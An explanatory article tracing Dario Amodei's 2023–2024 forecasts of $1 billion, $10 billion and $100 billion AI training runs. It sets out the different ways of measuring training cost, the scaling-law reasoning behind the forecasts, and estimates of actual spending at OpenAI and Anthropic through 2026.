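# Dario Amodei's forecasts of $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion AI training runs

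## What Amodei predicted, and what a training run costs

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. He previously worked at Baidu, Google and OpenAI, where he led the development of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. In interviews in 2023 and 2024, he said that the cost of training a leading model, then about $100 million, would rise to $1 billion in 2024 and to about $10 billion a year or two later. In June 2024 he said it could reach $100 billion by 2027.

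A training run is the computation that produces such a model. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which start out arbitrary. During the run, thousands of specialised chips process text and other data for weeks or months, repeatedly adjusting the parameters so that the model predicts the data slightly better each time. The research group Epoch AI points out that people who quote the price of training a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) often count only the final run, which produces the released version, and leave out the earlier experiments.

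The cost of a training run is hard to define because the chips can be used again afterward. A company that buys $1 billion of hardware and trains one model on it for three months still has most of the hardware's value left. A run on $1 billion of hardware therefore costs roughly a tenth as much as a $1 billion run. Amodei, speaking off the cuff, used both kinds of figure.

### The statements of 2023 and 2024

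These spending steps predate the interviews. In OpenAI's early days, when the company was spending about $10,000 on a model, Amodei and his colleagues there were already projecting what would happen if they spent $100 million, $1 billion or $10 billion. They had found scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors shrink predictably as computing, data and model size grow. Amodei told this story to the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein in an April 2024 interview, which *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated* (2024) reproduces.

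Amodei gave an early public version of the forecast in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, which the directory Metacast, in a 2023 listing of the same title, dates to 8 August 2023. He expected spending on the biggest models to grow roughly a hundredfold, and he agreed that the models of the day, GPT-4 and Claude 2, cost on the order of $100 million. He named no year. Patel, asking how Anthropic could keep up, spoke of "$10 billion training runs" two to three years out, and Amodei answered without contesting the number. Amodei said the economy would produce this growth "left to itself", but that safety concerns or governments might interrupt it.

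Amodei added dates within weeks. That same August, according to Meyer (2024), *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, he suggested that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz posted a fuller version on 25 September 2023. In it, Amodei and Midha (2023), *Improving AI*, Amodei estimated that the most expensive existing models cost $100 million, give or take a factor of two, and said he expected several companies to reach $1 billion the next year. He gave Klein nearly the same sequence in April 2024, and The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten* quotes that passage word for word.

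Amodei added the $100 billion figure in two later interviews. One is *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic* (2024), an episode of "In Good Company", the podcast of Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund. The other is episode *#452* of Lex Fridman's podcast, a conversation of about five hours in November 2024. Marketing AI Institute's *Inside Anthropic's AI Development* summarises it.

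| Published | Source | Amount | Date forecast | Model, run or cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 August 2023 | Patel | About 100 times current spending | None given | Spending on the largest models |
| August 2023 | Meyer | Over $1 billion | 2024 | Model |
| | | $10 billion | 2025 ("may") | Model |
| 25 September 2023 | Amodei and Midha | About $1 billion | 2024 | Model |
| | | Several billion, "perhaps even $10B" | 2025 | Model |
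| 12 April 2024 | Klein transcript | Near $1 billion | Release in late 2024 or early 2025 | Model, at the cost of chips times hours |
| | | $5 billion or $10 billion | 2025 and 2026 | Model |
| 26 June 2024 | Norges Bank Investment Management | Near $1 billion | Already in training | Model |
| | | About $10 billion | Training could start in 2025 | Run |
| | | $10 billion or $100 billion | "2025, 2026, maybe 2027" | Model |
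| November 2024 | Fridman | About $1 billion | 2024 | Unclear: the "scale" of leading companies |
| | | A few billion | 2025 | Unclear, as above |
| | | Above $10 billion | 2026 ("may") | Unclear, as above |
| | | $100 billion | 2027 | Cluster |

Amodei's date for the $1 billion run hardly changed over these fifteen months. His date for the $10 billion run slipped by about a year. He first gave 2025, then 2025 and 2026 together, and by November 2024 he gave 2026. Some of that slippage may be because he didn't consistently distinguish the start of training from the finished model. A run that starts late in 2025 yields a model in 2026, so his June remark that training could start in 2025 is compatible with his November one.

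Amodei's November figures described the scale at which the leading companies were operating, which could mean the cost of a single run but could as easily mean a year of spending on training, or the hardware. Marketing AI Institute interprets them as the cost of single runs: about $1 billion at the time, a few billion the following year, and more than $10 billion in 2026. Only the $100 billion figure clearly refers to something specific, a cluster, which is the linked chips, networking and buildings on which a run takes place. Amodei predicted only that companies would have ambitions to build clusters of that size by 2027.

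### The Norges Bank interview

Amodei's most widely circulated forecast came in June 2024, when Nicolai Tangen, who heads Norges Bank Investment Management, asked him how far off artificial general intelligence was. Amodei said that models were improving along a smooth exponential and that no single moment would separate the generally intelligent ones from the rest. He said a model cost about $100 million "right now", and some models then in training cost "more like a billion". He said of the move to $10 billion or $100 billion, "I think that will happen in 2025, 2026, maybe 2027".

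If spending reached those levels, and if algorithms and chips kept improving quickly, Amodei saw "a good chance" that by that time there would be "models that are better than most humans at most things". He plainly expected the spending, but he treated the progress in algorithms and chips only as a condition, and "a good chance" is not a specific probability. The forecast is also stronger than the one he had given Patel ten months earlier, when he thought that within two or three years a model might pass for a generally well-educated person over an hour or so of conversation, but might still be unable to take over most AI research or change how the economy works.

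Tangen asked whether there would really be a $10 billion model the next year. Amodei replied that training models on that scale "could start sometime in 2025". Tangen said that not many people could take part in such a race, and that Anthropic did not have that much money. Amodei said Anthropic had raised a little over $8 billion in total, which was less than one such run would cost.

The wording is reasonably reliable, although the full transcript in circulation is machine-generated, misspells Anthropic as "Entropic" and in places runs the two speakers together. Norges Bank Investment Management's page for the episode dates it 26 June 2024 but has no transcript. Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway* and ITPro's *$100 billion to build an AI model?* both quote the central sentence, with the same amounts, dates and conditions as the machine transcript. ITPro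 also attributes the remark about "not many people" to Tangen, though the speaker is unclear in the machine transcript.

Taken literally, the sentence covers a tenfold range of cost and a three-year range of dates, so a single $10 billion model in 2027 would satisfy it. Popular accounts mostly reported the top of the cost range. Tom's Hardware announced "$100 billion models coming" in its headline and left the conditions for the body of the article. ITPro opened by saying that costs could reach $100 billion "over the next decade", rather than within three years, but gave the right years a few lines later. In Entrepreneur, *How Much Does It Cost to Develop and Train AI?* (Shibu, 2024) put $100 million "at the lower end of the spectrum", although Amodei had meant it as the usual cost of a current model. The article also credited him with admitting that most startups could not afford the race,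 but in this interview Tangen made that point. Amodei responded by predicting plenty of business in small models and in products built on the large ones, although he had conceded much the same point to Klein in April.

### Four measures of cost

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful accounting of what a training run costs. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a convenient test case because the paper estimates its cost in several ways.

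The amortized cost of a run is the value the hardware loses during the run, as better chips appear, plus the cost of energy. For GPT-4 the estimate is $40 million.

The cloud rental price is simpler to calculate. It is the number of chips times the hours they ran times the hourly market rate for one chip. Cottier and colleagues found that it is about twice the amortized cost on average, which would put GPT-4 near $80 million. They expect it to overstate what leading developers pay, since these developers usually own their chips or have private agreements with a cloud provider.

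R&D compute includes all the computing used to develop models, from trial runs and failures to the final run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a single model's R&D compute is 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run, and including it raises GPT-4's amortized hardware cost to $90 million. The multiple can be much larger across a whole company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The rest went to work such as scaling experiments, basic research and generating synthetic training data. Epoch AI's count of final runs excludes even the "derisking" runs that a company makes to prepare for them. Pay for research staff, including equity, made up 29 to 49 percent of the full development cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined most closely.

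Cluster cost is the full purchase price of the installation, the measure that matters to someone who has to raise the capital. The chips, servers and networking used for GPT-4 cost about $800 million to acquire, twenty times the amortized cost of the same run, and the buildings would be extra.

The cost of this one model is therefore $40 million, $80 million, $90 million or $800 million, depending on what is counted. Meyer reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has put it at "more than" $100 million. Altman did not specify what that included, but it would fit the full cost of development, including salaries. Amodei's starting point was $100 million, and he gave Klein a margin of "factor two or three". That is compatible with all of these figures except the $800 million for the cluster.

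The Klein transcript also contains the best evidence of which measure Amodei meant. He explains there that the number of chips times the time they run "is essentially dollar value", because companies most commonly rent them by the hour. This describes the cloud rental price, but Cottier and colleagues, citing the same interview, take his $1 billion to be an amortized cost. The two measures differ by a factor of about two, which matters little when each step in the forecast is a factor of ten. Confusing either measure with cluster cost is a much bigger mistake.

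### From the run to the hardware

Suppose a run lasts 90 days on hardware with a working life of four years, and spread the purchase price evenly over that life. The run uses up

90 ÷ (4 × 365) ≈ 6.2 percent

of the price. A cluster that cost $100 billion then yields a run of about $6 billion. Going the other way, a $10 billion run needs $10 billion ÷ 0.062, or about $160 billion of hardware. Energy and staff are left out.

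The four-year period and the even spread are both assumptions. Cottier and colleagues instead assume that hardware loses 0.14 orders of magnitude of its value each year, which leaves it worth about 72 percent of its purchase price after one year. A 90-day run then uses up about 8 percent of the purchase price on new hardware and just under 6 percent on year-old hardware. Their two figures for GPT-4, $40 million against $800 million, give 5 percent. The result of the simple calculation falls within this range. Using rental prices changes the answer more, because the customer also pays the cloud company's markup.

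| Way of charging for a 90-day run | Share of hardware price | Run on a $100 billion cluster | Hardware for a $10 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread over four years | 6.2% | $6 billion | $160 billion |
| Depreciation rule of Cottier and colleagues, new hardware | 7.9% | $8 billion | $126 billion |
| Same rule, hardware one year old | 5.8% | $6 billion | $174 billion |
| Rental, at twice the even spread | 12% | $12 billion | $81 billion |

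A longer run would raise the share in proportion: 180 days on the even spread also comes to 12 percent.

Amodei applied the $100 billion figure to the cost of a model in June 2024 and to the cost of a cluster in November 2024. A $100 billion run lasting 90 days would need about $1.6 trillion of hardware, or about $800 billion if the run is priced at rental rates. A $100 billion cluster supports a run of perhaps $6 billion to $12 billion, so the second forecast is smaller than the first by a factor of eight to sixteen. It is hard to tell whether Amodei had lowered his expectations in those five months or was only being more precise about what would cost $100 billion.

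There is some reason to think that people meant the cost of the cluster all along. Meyer had reported in April 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI were considering a $100 billion data centre project called Stargate, so the figure was already being discussed as a price for hardware. Tom's Hardware presented Amodei's $100 billion estimate as the cost of training a model, then cited Stargate as a sign that the estimate was on track.

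The same check suggests that the other November figures are not the costs of single runs. A run costing more than $10 billion in 2026 would need more than $80 billion to $160 billion of hardware, a year before the companies hoped to be building $100 billion clusters. The sequence makes sense if the 2026 figure is the cost of a cluster or a company's training budget for the year.

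## Why Amodei expected costs to rise tenfold

Amodei never set out his reasoning in one place, but across several interviews and an essay it comes to four claims:

1. More compute reliably gives a better model.
2. When a given quality of model becomes cheaper to train, companies put the saving into training a better one.
3. Each model earns enough to pay for a larger one.
4. Companies can get the chips, electricity and capital for the larger run in time.

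The evidence is strongest for the effect of compute. The claim about earnings is the weakest, because by Amodei's own figures a model's earnings cover only a fraction of its successor's cost.

### Compute and prediction error

A language model's prediction error is called its loss. The loss is higher the less probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. Scaling laws are power laws, as Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*. For compute alone the law is

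L = A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the compute, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to a series of smaller runs. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line, so researchers can extend it to runs that nobody has paid for yet.

Costs multiply because α is small. Suppose, for illustration, that α = 0.05, cost is proportional to compute, and a $100 million run reaches a loss of 2.00.

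| Cost of run | Loss | Improvement on previous run | Extra spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2.00 | | |
| $1 billion | 1.78 | 0.22 | $0.9 billion |
| $10 billion | 1.59 | 0.19 | $9 billion |
| $100 billion | 1.42 | 0.17 | $90 billion |

Each tenfold increase cuts the loss by about 11 percent. Adding a fixed sum helps less as budgets grow. An extra $1 billion takes 3.4 percent off the loss of a $1 billion run, but only 0.5 percent off that of a $10 billion run. A company that wants each generation to improve on the last by a similar proportion therefore has to multiply its budget. The formula doesn't require the multiplier to be ten or determine how often the budget must rise. Those depend on what the company can afford and what customers will pay for.

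The argument also assumes that models with lower loss do more useful work, which is what customers pay for. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei illustrated this link with hypothetical examples rather than measurements. A $1 million model might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. He wrote that another factor of ten may be the difference between an undergraduate and a PhD student.

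Amodei was confident because the trend had already held over a wide range of costs. He said in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an event at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that OpenAI's early projections were based on measurements of models that cost $1,000 to $10,000 to train. Going from $10,000 to $100 million takes four tenfold increases. Reaching $10 billion takes two more, a fairly modest extrapolation by comparison.

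Even people at Anthropic had doubts. Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, acknowledged in December 2024 that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Clark thought scaling was continuing through the compute that models use after training. On the Big Technology Podcast (2025), Amodei said he saw no diminishing returns in Anthropic's models, but he put the chance that models would stop improving within two years at 20 or 25 percent, perhaps for lack of data or compute.

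The scaling law is also less well established for reinforcement learning (RL), the newer stage of training. RL follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. In RL, the model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. When Amodei returned to Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*), Patel pointed out that nobody had published a scaling law for RL. Amodei replied that RL follows the same pattern as pretraining. He said that scores on mathematics contests rise with the logarithm of training time and that Anthropic sees this across a wide variety of other tasks, though outsiders have to take most of this on trust.

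### Cheaper training and larger budgets

Amodei expected training budgets to grow even as better methods cut the cost of training. In the Norges Bank Investment Management interview, Tangen asked him about the efficient, low-cost models of the French company Mistral. Amodei answered that he saw the whole curve relating cost to quality shifting, rather than costs levelling out. Companies could do more with less, he said, but could also "do even more with more resources".

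In the DeepSeek essay, Amodei described efficiency improvements as compute multipliers. A "2x compute multiplier" delivers the $10 million result for $5 million. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes finds one of 2, and very occasionally finds one of 10. He guessed that together they cut the cost of a given quality about fourfold a year. At the CFR event, he said spending was still rising something like tenfold a year. At those rates, the effective compute behind the best model (the budget multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) would grow fortyfold a year.

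Scaling laws don't imply that training budgets will rise as training becomes more efficient. That depends on demand. If customers were content with today's quality, a fourfold efficiency gain would cut budgets by three quarters. Amodei expected budgets to rise because he thought the next level of quality was worth far more. In August 2025, he said on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison, that a pharmaceutical company will often value a model at the level of a smart PhD student about ten times as highly as one at the level of an undergraduate. He may be right that spending will rise but wrong about how fast. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimated that spending on training was growing by a factor of about 2.6 a year. At that rate, a tenfold rise takes nearly two and a half years.

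#### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek provided the most prominent test of Amodei's forecasts. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, which came close to leading US models on some tasks, and gave the training cost as $5.58 million. A month later it released R1, which added reinforcement learning to V3, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent. If a model that good could be trained for under $6 million, spending $1 billion on a training run seemed wasteful.

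Amodei replied that the comparison was wrong. He wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, not billions, and had been trained nine to twelve months earlier. On the usual trend, an equivalent model would be about four times cheaper after a year. He also estimated that matching V3's quality took about half as much compute as matching Sonnet's, so a cost eight times lower would have been normal. Eight times V3's $5.58 million is about $45 million. If Sonnet cost less than that, as "a few" tens of millions allows, DeepSeek did no better than the trend. But Amodei did not disclose Sonnet's exact cost, and his estimate of V3's quality is a competitor's.

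The $5.58 million also covers only the final run. Bank of America called the figure "misleading" because it left out research, experiments and data, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek owned 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, and concluded that the company's total spending was not vastly different from that of US developers. Comparing the cost of one run with the full purchase price of the chips exaggerates the difference. Spread evenly over four years, $1 billion of chips costs about $62 million per 90 days. That still supports Amodei's point, but the ratio to the final run's cost is about eleven to one instead of 180 to one.

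V3 is good evidence that a given quality of model gets cheaper, but it has little bearing on whether companies then spend more. Amodei was also writing as an advocate, since the essay's purpose was to defend US controls on chip exports to China.

#### The 2026 acceleration

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

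Under a power law, loss depends on the logarithm of effective compute. If effective compute had been doubling every year, it would now have to grow about 128-fold a year (2 to the power of 7) for loss to fall seven times as fast.

The chart plots loss against release date, though, so a larger budget and a better method would bend the line in the same way. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), offers a fairly mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026. It applied two years of accumulated research at once and had plenty of spare compute for several larger runs in quick succession. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise observes that pretraining loss had barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If so, part of the acceleration comes from an artificially slow starting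 point. Mowshowitz also reports the researcher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, but doubts it.

Knowing the compute behind each model would help, but probably wouldn't fully separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger budgets. Many improvements bring substantial gains only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Most of that gain depends on someone paying for the larger run, so it can't be credited to the method or the budget alone.

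Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the gains from better data and better models at small scale. They took a publicly known training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on the combinations, and compared them on fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44 times in six years, or 1.9 times a year, well below Amodei's fourfold. However, their training runs were tiny, and Davidson's kind of improvement hardly shows at that scale. They also didn't test hardware or RL.

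OpenAI's curve also omits RL. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on RL at all. The acceleration is therefore evidence that pretraining was producing gains again in 2026, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from OpenAI spending more.

### Whether a model pays for its successor

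Amodei argues that AI companies are better businesses than they look. On Cheeky Pint, he gave the example, which he called cartoonish, of a company that trains one model a year and sells it the year after.

| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
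| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

The company's losses grow about tenfold a year, even though each model, considered as a separate company, brings in twice what it cost. The 2023 model cost $100 million and brought in $200 million, and the 2024 model cost $1 billion and brought in $2 billion.

Amodei's arithmetic is right, except that it leaves out the cost of inference, as he noted. But a model that earns twice its cost brings in only a fifth of the money needed for a successor ten times as expensive, such as $200 million toward a $1 billion model or $2 billion toward a $10 billion one. Investors have to supply the rest, which grows from $800 million to $8 billion and then $80 billion. In February 2026, Amodei gave a more favorable example on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in which a $1 billion model earns $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, leaving $3 billion toward a $10 billion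 successor.

The example is also very sensitive to growth. Suppose, still leaving out inference, that the company has trained its $10 billion model and is waiting for the 2026 revenue.

| Revenue growth in 2026 | Revenue | Return on the $10 billion model | Company's result if the next model costs $100 billion | Company's result if it costs $10 billion again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | $20 billion | +$10 billion | −$80 billion | +$10 billion |
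| Fivefold | $10 billion | None | −$90 billion | None |
| Twofold | $4 billion | −$6 billion | −$96 billion | −$6 billion |

The model only breaks even at fivefold growth, and at twofold growth it loses more than half of what it cost. Amodei described two ways the process could end. Either the numbers get so large that models can't grow any further, and the business becomes very profitable, or models stop improving and the company takes a one-time loss on the last one.

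Patel objected that the company can't stop training new models and collect the profit, because it would have good margins for a couple of months and then lose them to whoever had a better model. Amodei agreed. He expects spending to level off across the industry eventually, because it can't outgrow the economy for long. Until then, the next model is a running cost of staying in business, which the model-by-model accounts leave out. The final column of the table is therefore optimistic for a company whose rivals go on to train the $100 billion model.

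By February 2026 Amodei was explaining why Anthropic did not buy all the compute that its growth seemed to justify. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* that a company has to build or reserve a data centre one to two years before using it. Anthropic began 2026 with revenue running at about $10 billion a year, after growing tenfold annually. Two more years at that rate would bring revenue to $1 trillion a year at the end of 2027, and in principle Anthropic could order $1 trillion a year of compute to match. But Amodei said that if revenue then reached only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

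Larger errors in the growth rate would leave a far bigger gap between revenue and the bill. Fivefold growth would bring revenue to $250 billion by the end of 2027, against a bill of $1 trillion a year. If the growth came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion. But buying too little only means turning customers away. A company should therefore order much less than it would need if its trend continued, and Amodei spoke of supporting "hundreds of billions, not trillions".

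He gave Patel another reason for restraint, which follows from the scaling laws. If a company with $100 billion of compute raises the share it uses for training from 50 to 70 percent, it trains with 1.4 times as much. On a logarithmic scale that is only about 15 percent of a tenfold step, and the extra $20 billion might do more good serving customers or paying engineers. This is consistent with his denial of diminishing returns in 2025, because each tenfold step can bring a similar improvement even if each extra dollar brings less.

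### Supply, and other uses for compute

Even the richest AI companies need time to build data centres for larger training runs, and they can't always buy the hardware when they need it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the pause in ever-larger pretraining runs partly to AI companies running out of GPUs, the chips that do the training. It cites an estimate by a researcher at Epoch AI that a run of 10^27 operations would take at least 200,000 GPUs, when OpenAI had about 500,000 for all its work. GPT-4 reportedly needed about 25,000 older GPUs.

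Amodei accepts much of this. He told the Big Technology Podcast that energy and capital often limit data centres, and that some announced projects don't have funding yet. On Patel's podcast he raised the question of why Anthropic hadn't ordered $10 trillion of compute, and his first answer was that nobody could produce that much.

His own estimate of supply doesn't support tenfold growth either. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the industry was building perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and that the figure was rising roughly threefold a year. If training runs keep the same share of the total and the price of a gigawatt stays the same, the cost of a run would also triple each year, from $1 billion in 2024 to $3 billion in 2025, $9 billion in 2026 and $27 billion in 2027. Reaching $100 billion in 2027 would require costs to grow about 4.6 times a year, so single runs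 would have to use a rapidly growing share of the industry's chips.

Large pretraining runs have probably been competing with more attractive uses of the same resources, such as reinforcement learning (RL). In his January 2025 essay, Amodei described RL as so early on its scaling curve that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. A company that can get those gains has little reason to start a $10 billion pretraining run. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, yet they scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to RL. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. Models therefore improved quickly while pretraining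 hardly advanced, at least at OpenAI.

How far this counts against Amodei depends on what companies spent the money on. RL adjusts the model's parameters, so it is part of the training run, and he expected companies to raise spending on it to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. On that view, cheap RL delayed the $10 billion run but did not remove the need for it. Spending on experiments and inference counts more against him, because neither is part of the final run. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, thinks that letting models use more compute on each task, which is inference, has probably sped up progress.

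Inference can also take chips from training. Amodei told Patel that a company first decides how much compute to buy, and customer demand then determines how much is left for research. If demand is higher than expected, profits rise and research "gets squeezed". Strong sales, which are supposed to finance the larger run, can therefore delay it until more data centres are ready.

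## What was spent from 2024 to 2026

AI companies rarely disclose what a training run cost, so the main ways to check Amodei's figures are to estimate the cost from the number of arithmetic operations the run took, or to look at the company's total computing bill, which no single run can exceed. By both measures, the largest runs of 2024 and 2025 cost much less than he forecast, while annual budgets and hardware plans came much closer to his figures.

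### Single runs

Cottier and colleagues had already measured how fast costs were rising when Amodei spoke to Norges Bank Investment Management. They took 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. For the hardware behind each run they used the formula

cost ≈ value of one chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

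and then added energy. There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.32 is their depreciation rule written as an annual rate.

Training costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Calculating costs from cloud rental prices gave nearly the same rate, 2.5. Excluding models trained on Google's in-house chips, whose production costs the researchers had to estimate, made more difference and brought the rate closer to 3.

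GPT-4 was the most expensive run in the data at $40 million, ahead of Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the start of 2027 is about 3.8 years, which gives

$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion

or between $0.6 billion and $2.3 billion at the ends of the interval. Amodei expected the $1 billion run in 2024, more than two years ahead of this trend.

OpenAI's 2024 spending fits the trend better. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $500 million on the final training runs for all its releases that year, including GPT-4.5, so none of them cost $1 billion. Final runs took only about 10 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute. The share was also low at Z.ai and MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their R&D compute when they listed on the stock market. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute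 spending*, estimate it at 12 percent for Z.ai and 23 percent for MiniMax.

The next generation didn't bring a tenfold increase either. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though it projected that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute would grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, but its forecast doesn't include a cost.

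Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, was cheaper still. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that the model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars and used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that later models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025). Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 operations.

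Denain and Wu give a formula for turning operations into dollars:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

These estimates assume that each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, that a pretraining run achieves 15 to 35 percent of that peak, and that each chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Under these assumptions, a run of 10^26 operations costs between $120 million and $560 million.

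The best evidence for 2026 is a remark that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made after Kaplan published the company's loss curve in December. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, and the commenter Vladimir Nesov, McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year took no more than 10^26 operations to train, including reinforcement learning, and that many took considerably fewer. Nesov points out that "most" may not include Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable. He uses 3 × 10^26 operations as a rough figure for Claude Fable 5.0 and guesses 1.5 × 10^27 for a larger run that Anthropic has postponed until January 2027.

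| Operations | Cost by Denain and Wu's formula | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | $0.12 billion to $0.56 billion | Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026; Grok-3 was above it |
| 3 × 10^26 | $0.36 billion to $1.7 billion | Claude Fable 5.0 (forum guess) |
| 1.5 × 10^27 | $1.8 billion to $8.4 billion | Anthropic's postponed run (forum guess) |

These conversions are rough. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, which would raise the cost, while chips newer than those in the formula would lower it. A $1 billion run by the end of 2026 still looks plausible, but a $10 billion run would need more operations than even Nesov's guess for 2027.

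Nesov traces the postponement to an essay in which Amodei lists voluntary steps Anthropic has taken to slow frontier AI development. Amodei had warned Patel in 2023 that safety concerns might interrupt the growth in spending, and if Nesov is right, they did so at Anthropic.

### Company budgets

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an application to sell shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. The computing costs below come from press reports and Epoch AI's analyses.

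| Period | Anthropic's compute and infrastructure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $433 million | Epoch AI's analysis |
| 2025 | About $6.8 billion | Epoch AI's estimate from press reports |
| First half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | Filing |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | Amended filing |

The half-year figure comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that compute cost 58 percent of the third quarter's $17 billion in revenue. The 2025 figure is the least certain, and Epoch AI, which produced it, calls it somewhat speculative. Epoch AI based it on The Information's reports of $4.1 billion in training spending, which it treats as all R&D compute, and of a profit margin that implies $2.7 billion for inference.

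In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. The 2025 estimate fits that rate well, since two years of fourfold growth from $433 million gives $6.9 billion. Spending takes about 20 months to rise tenfold at that rate, and about 25 months at OpenAI's. Amodei had said at the Council on Foreign Relations that spending was rising something like tenfold a year, which is faster than even Anthropic's total compute spending grew.

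Some of the recent increase reflects higher prices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic bought compute on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. The company had an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter and a net loss of $23.3 billion. Nolan explains that most of the net loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes that had risen in value. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, attributes the net loss largely to computing costs, which can't be right because the whole computing bill was under $10 billion.

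OpenAI has a bigger budget and, according to Epoch AI, has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. This is planned spending, so it is weaker evidence than Anthropic's reported costs.

### How much a single run can have cost

Anthropic's bill for training, experiments and inference came to $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, so no run that began and ended within those six months can have cost $10 billion, and the most expensive must have cost much less. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of the bill went on serving customers. If the other $6 billion or so all went on R&D, and final runs took the same 10 to 23 percent of R&D spending as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, Anthropic's final runs in that half-year cost between $0.6 billion and $1.4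 billion in total.

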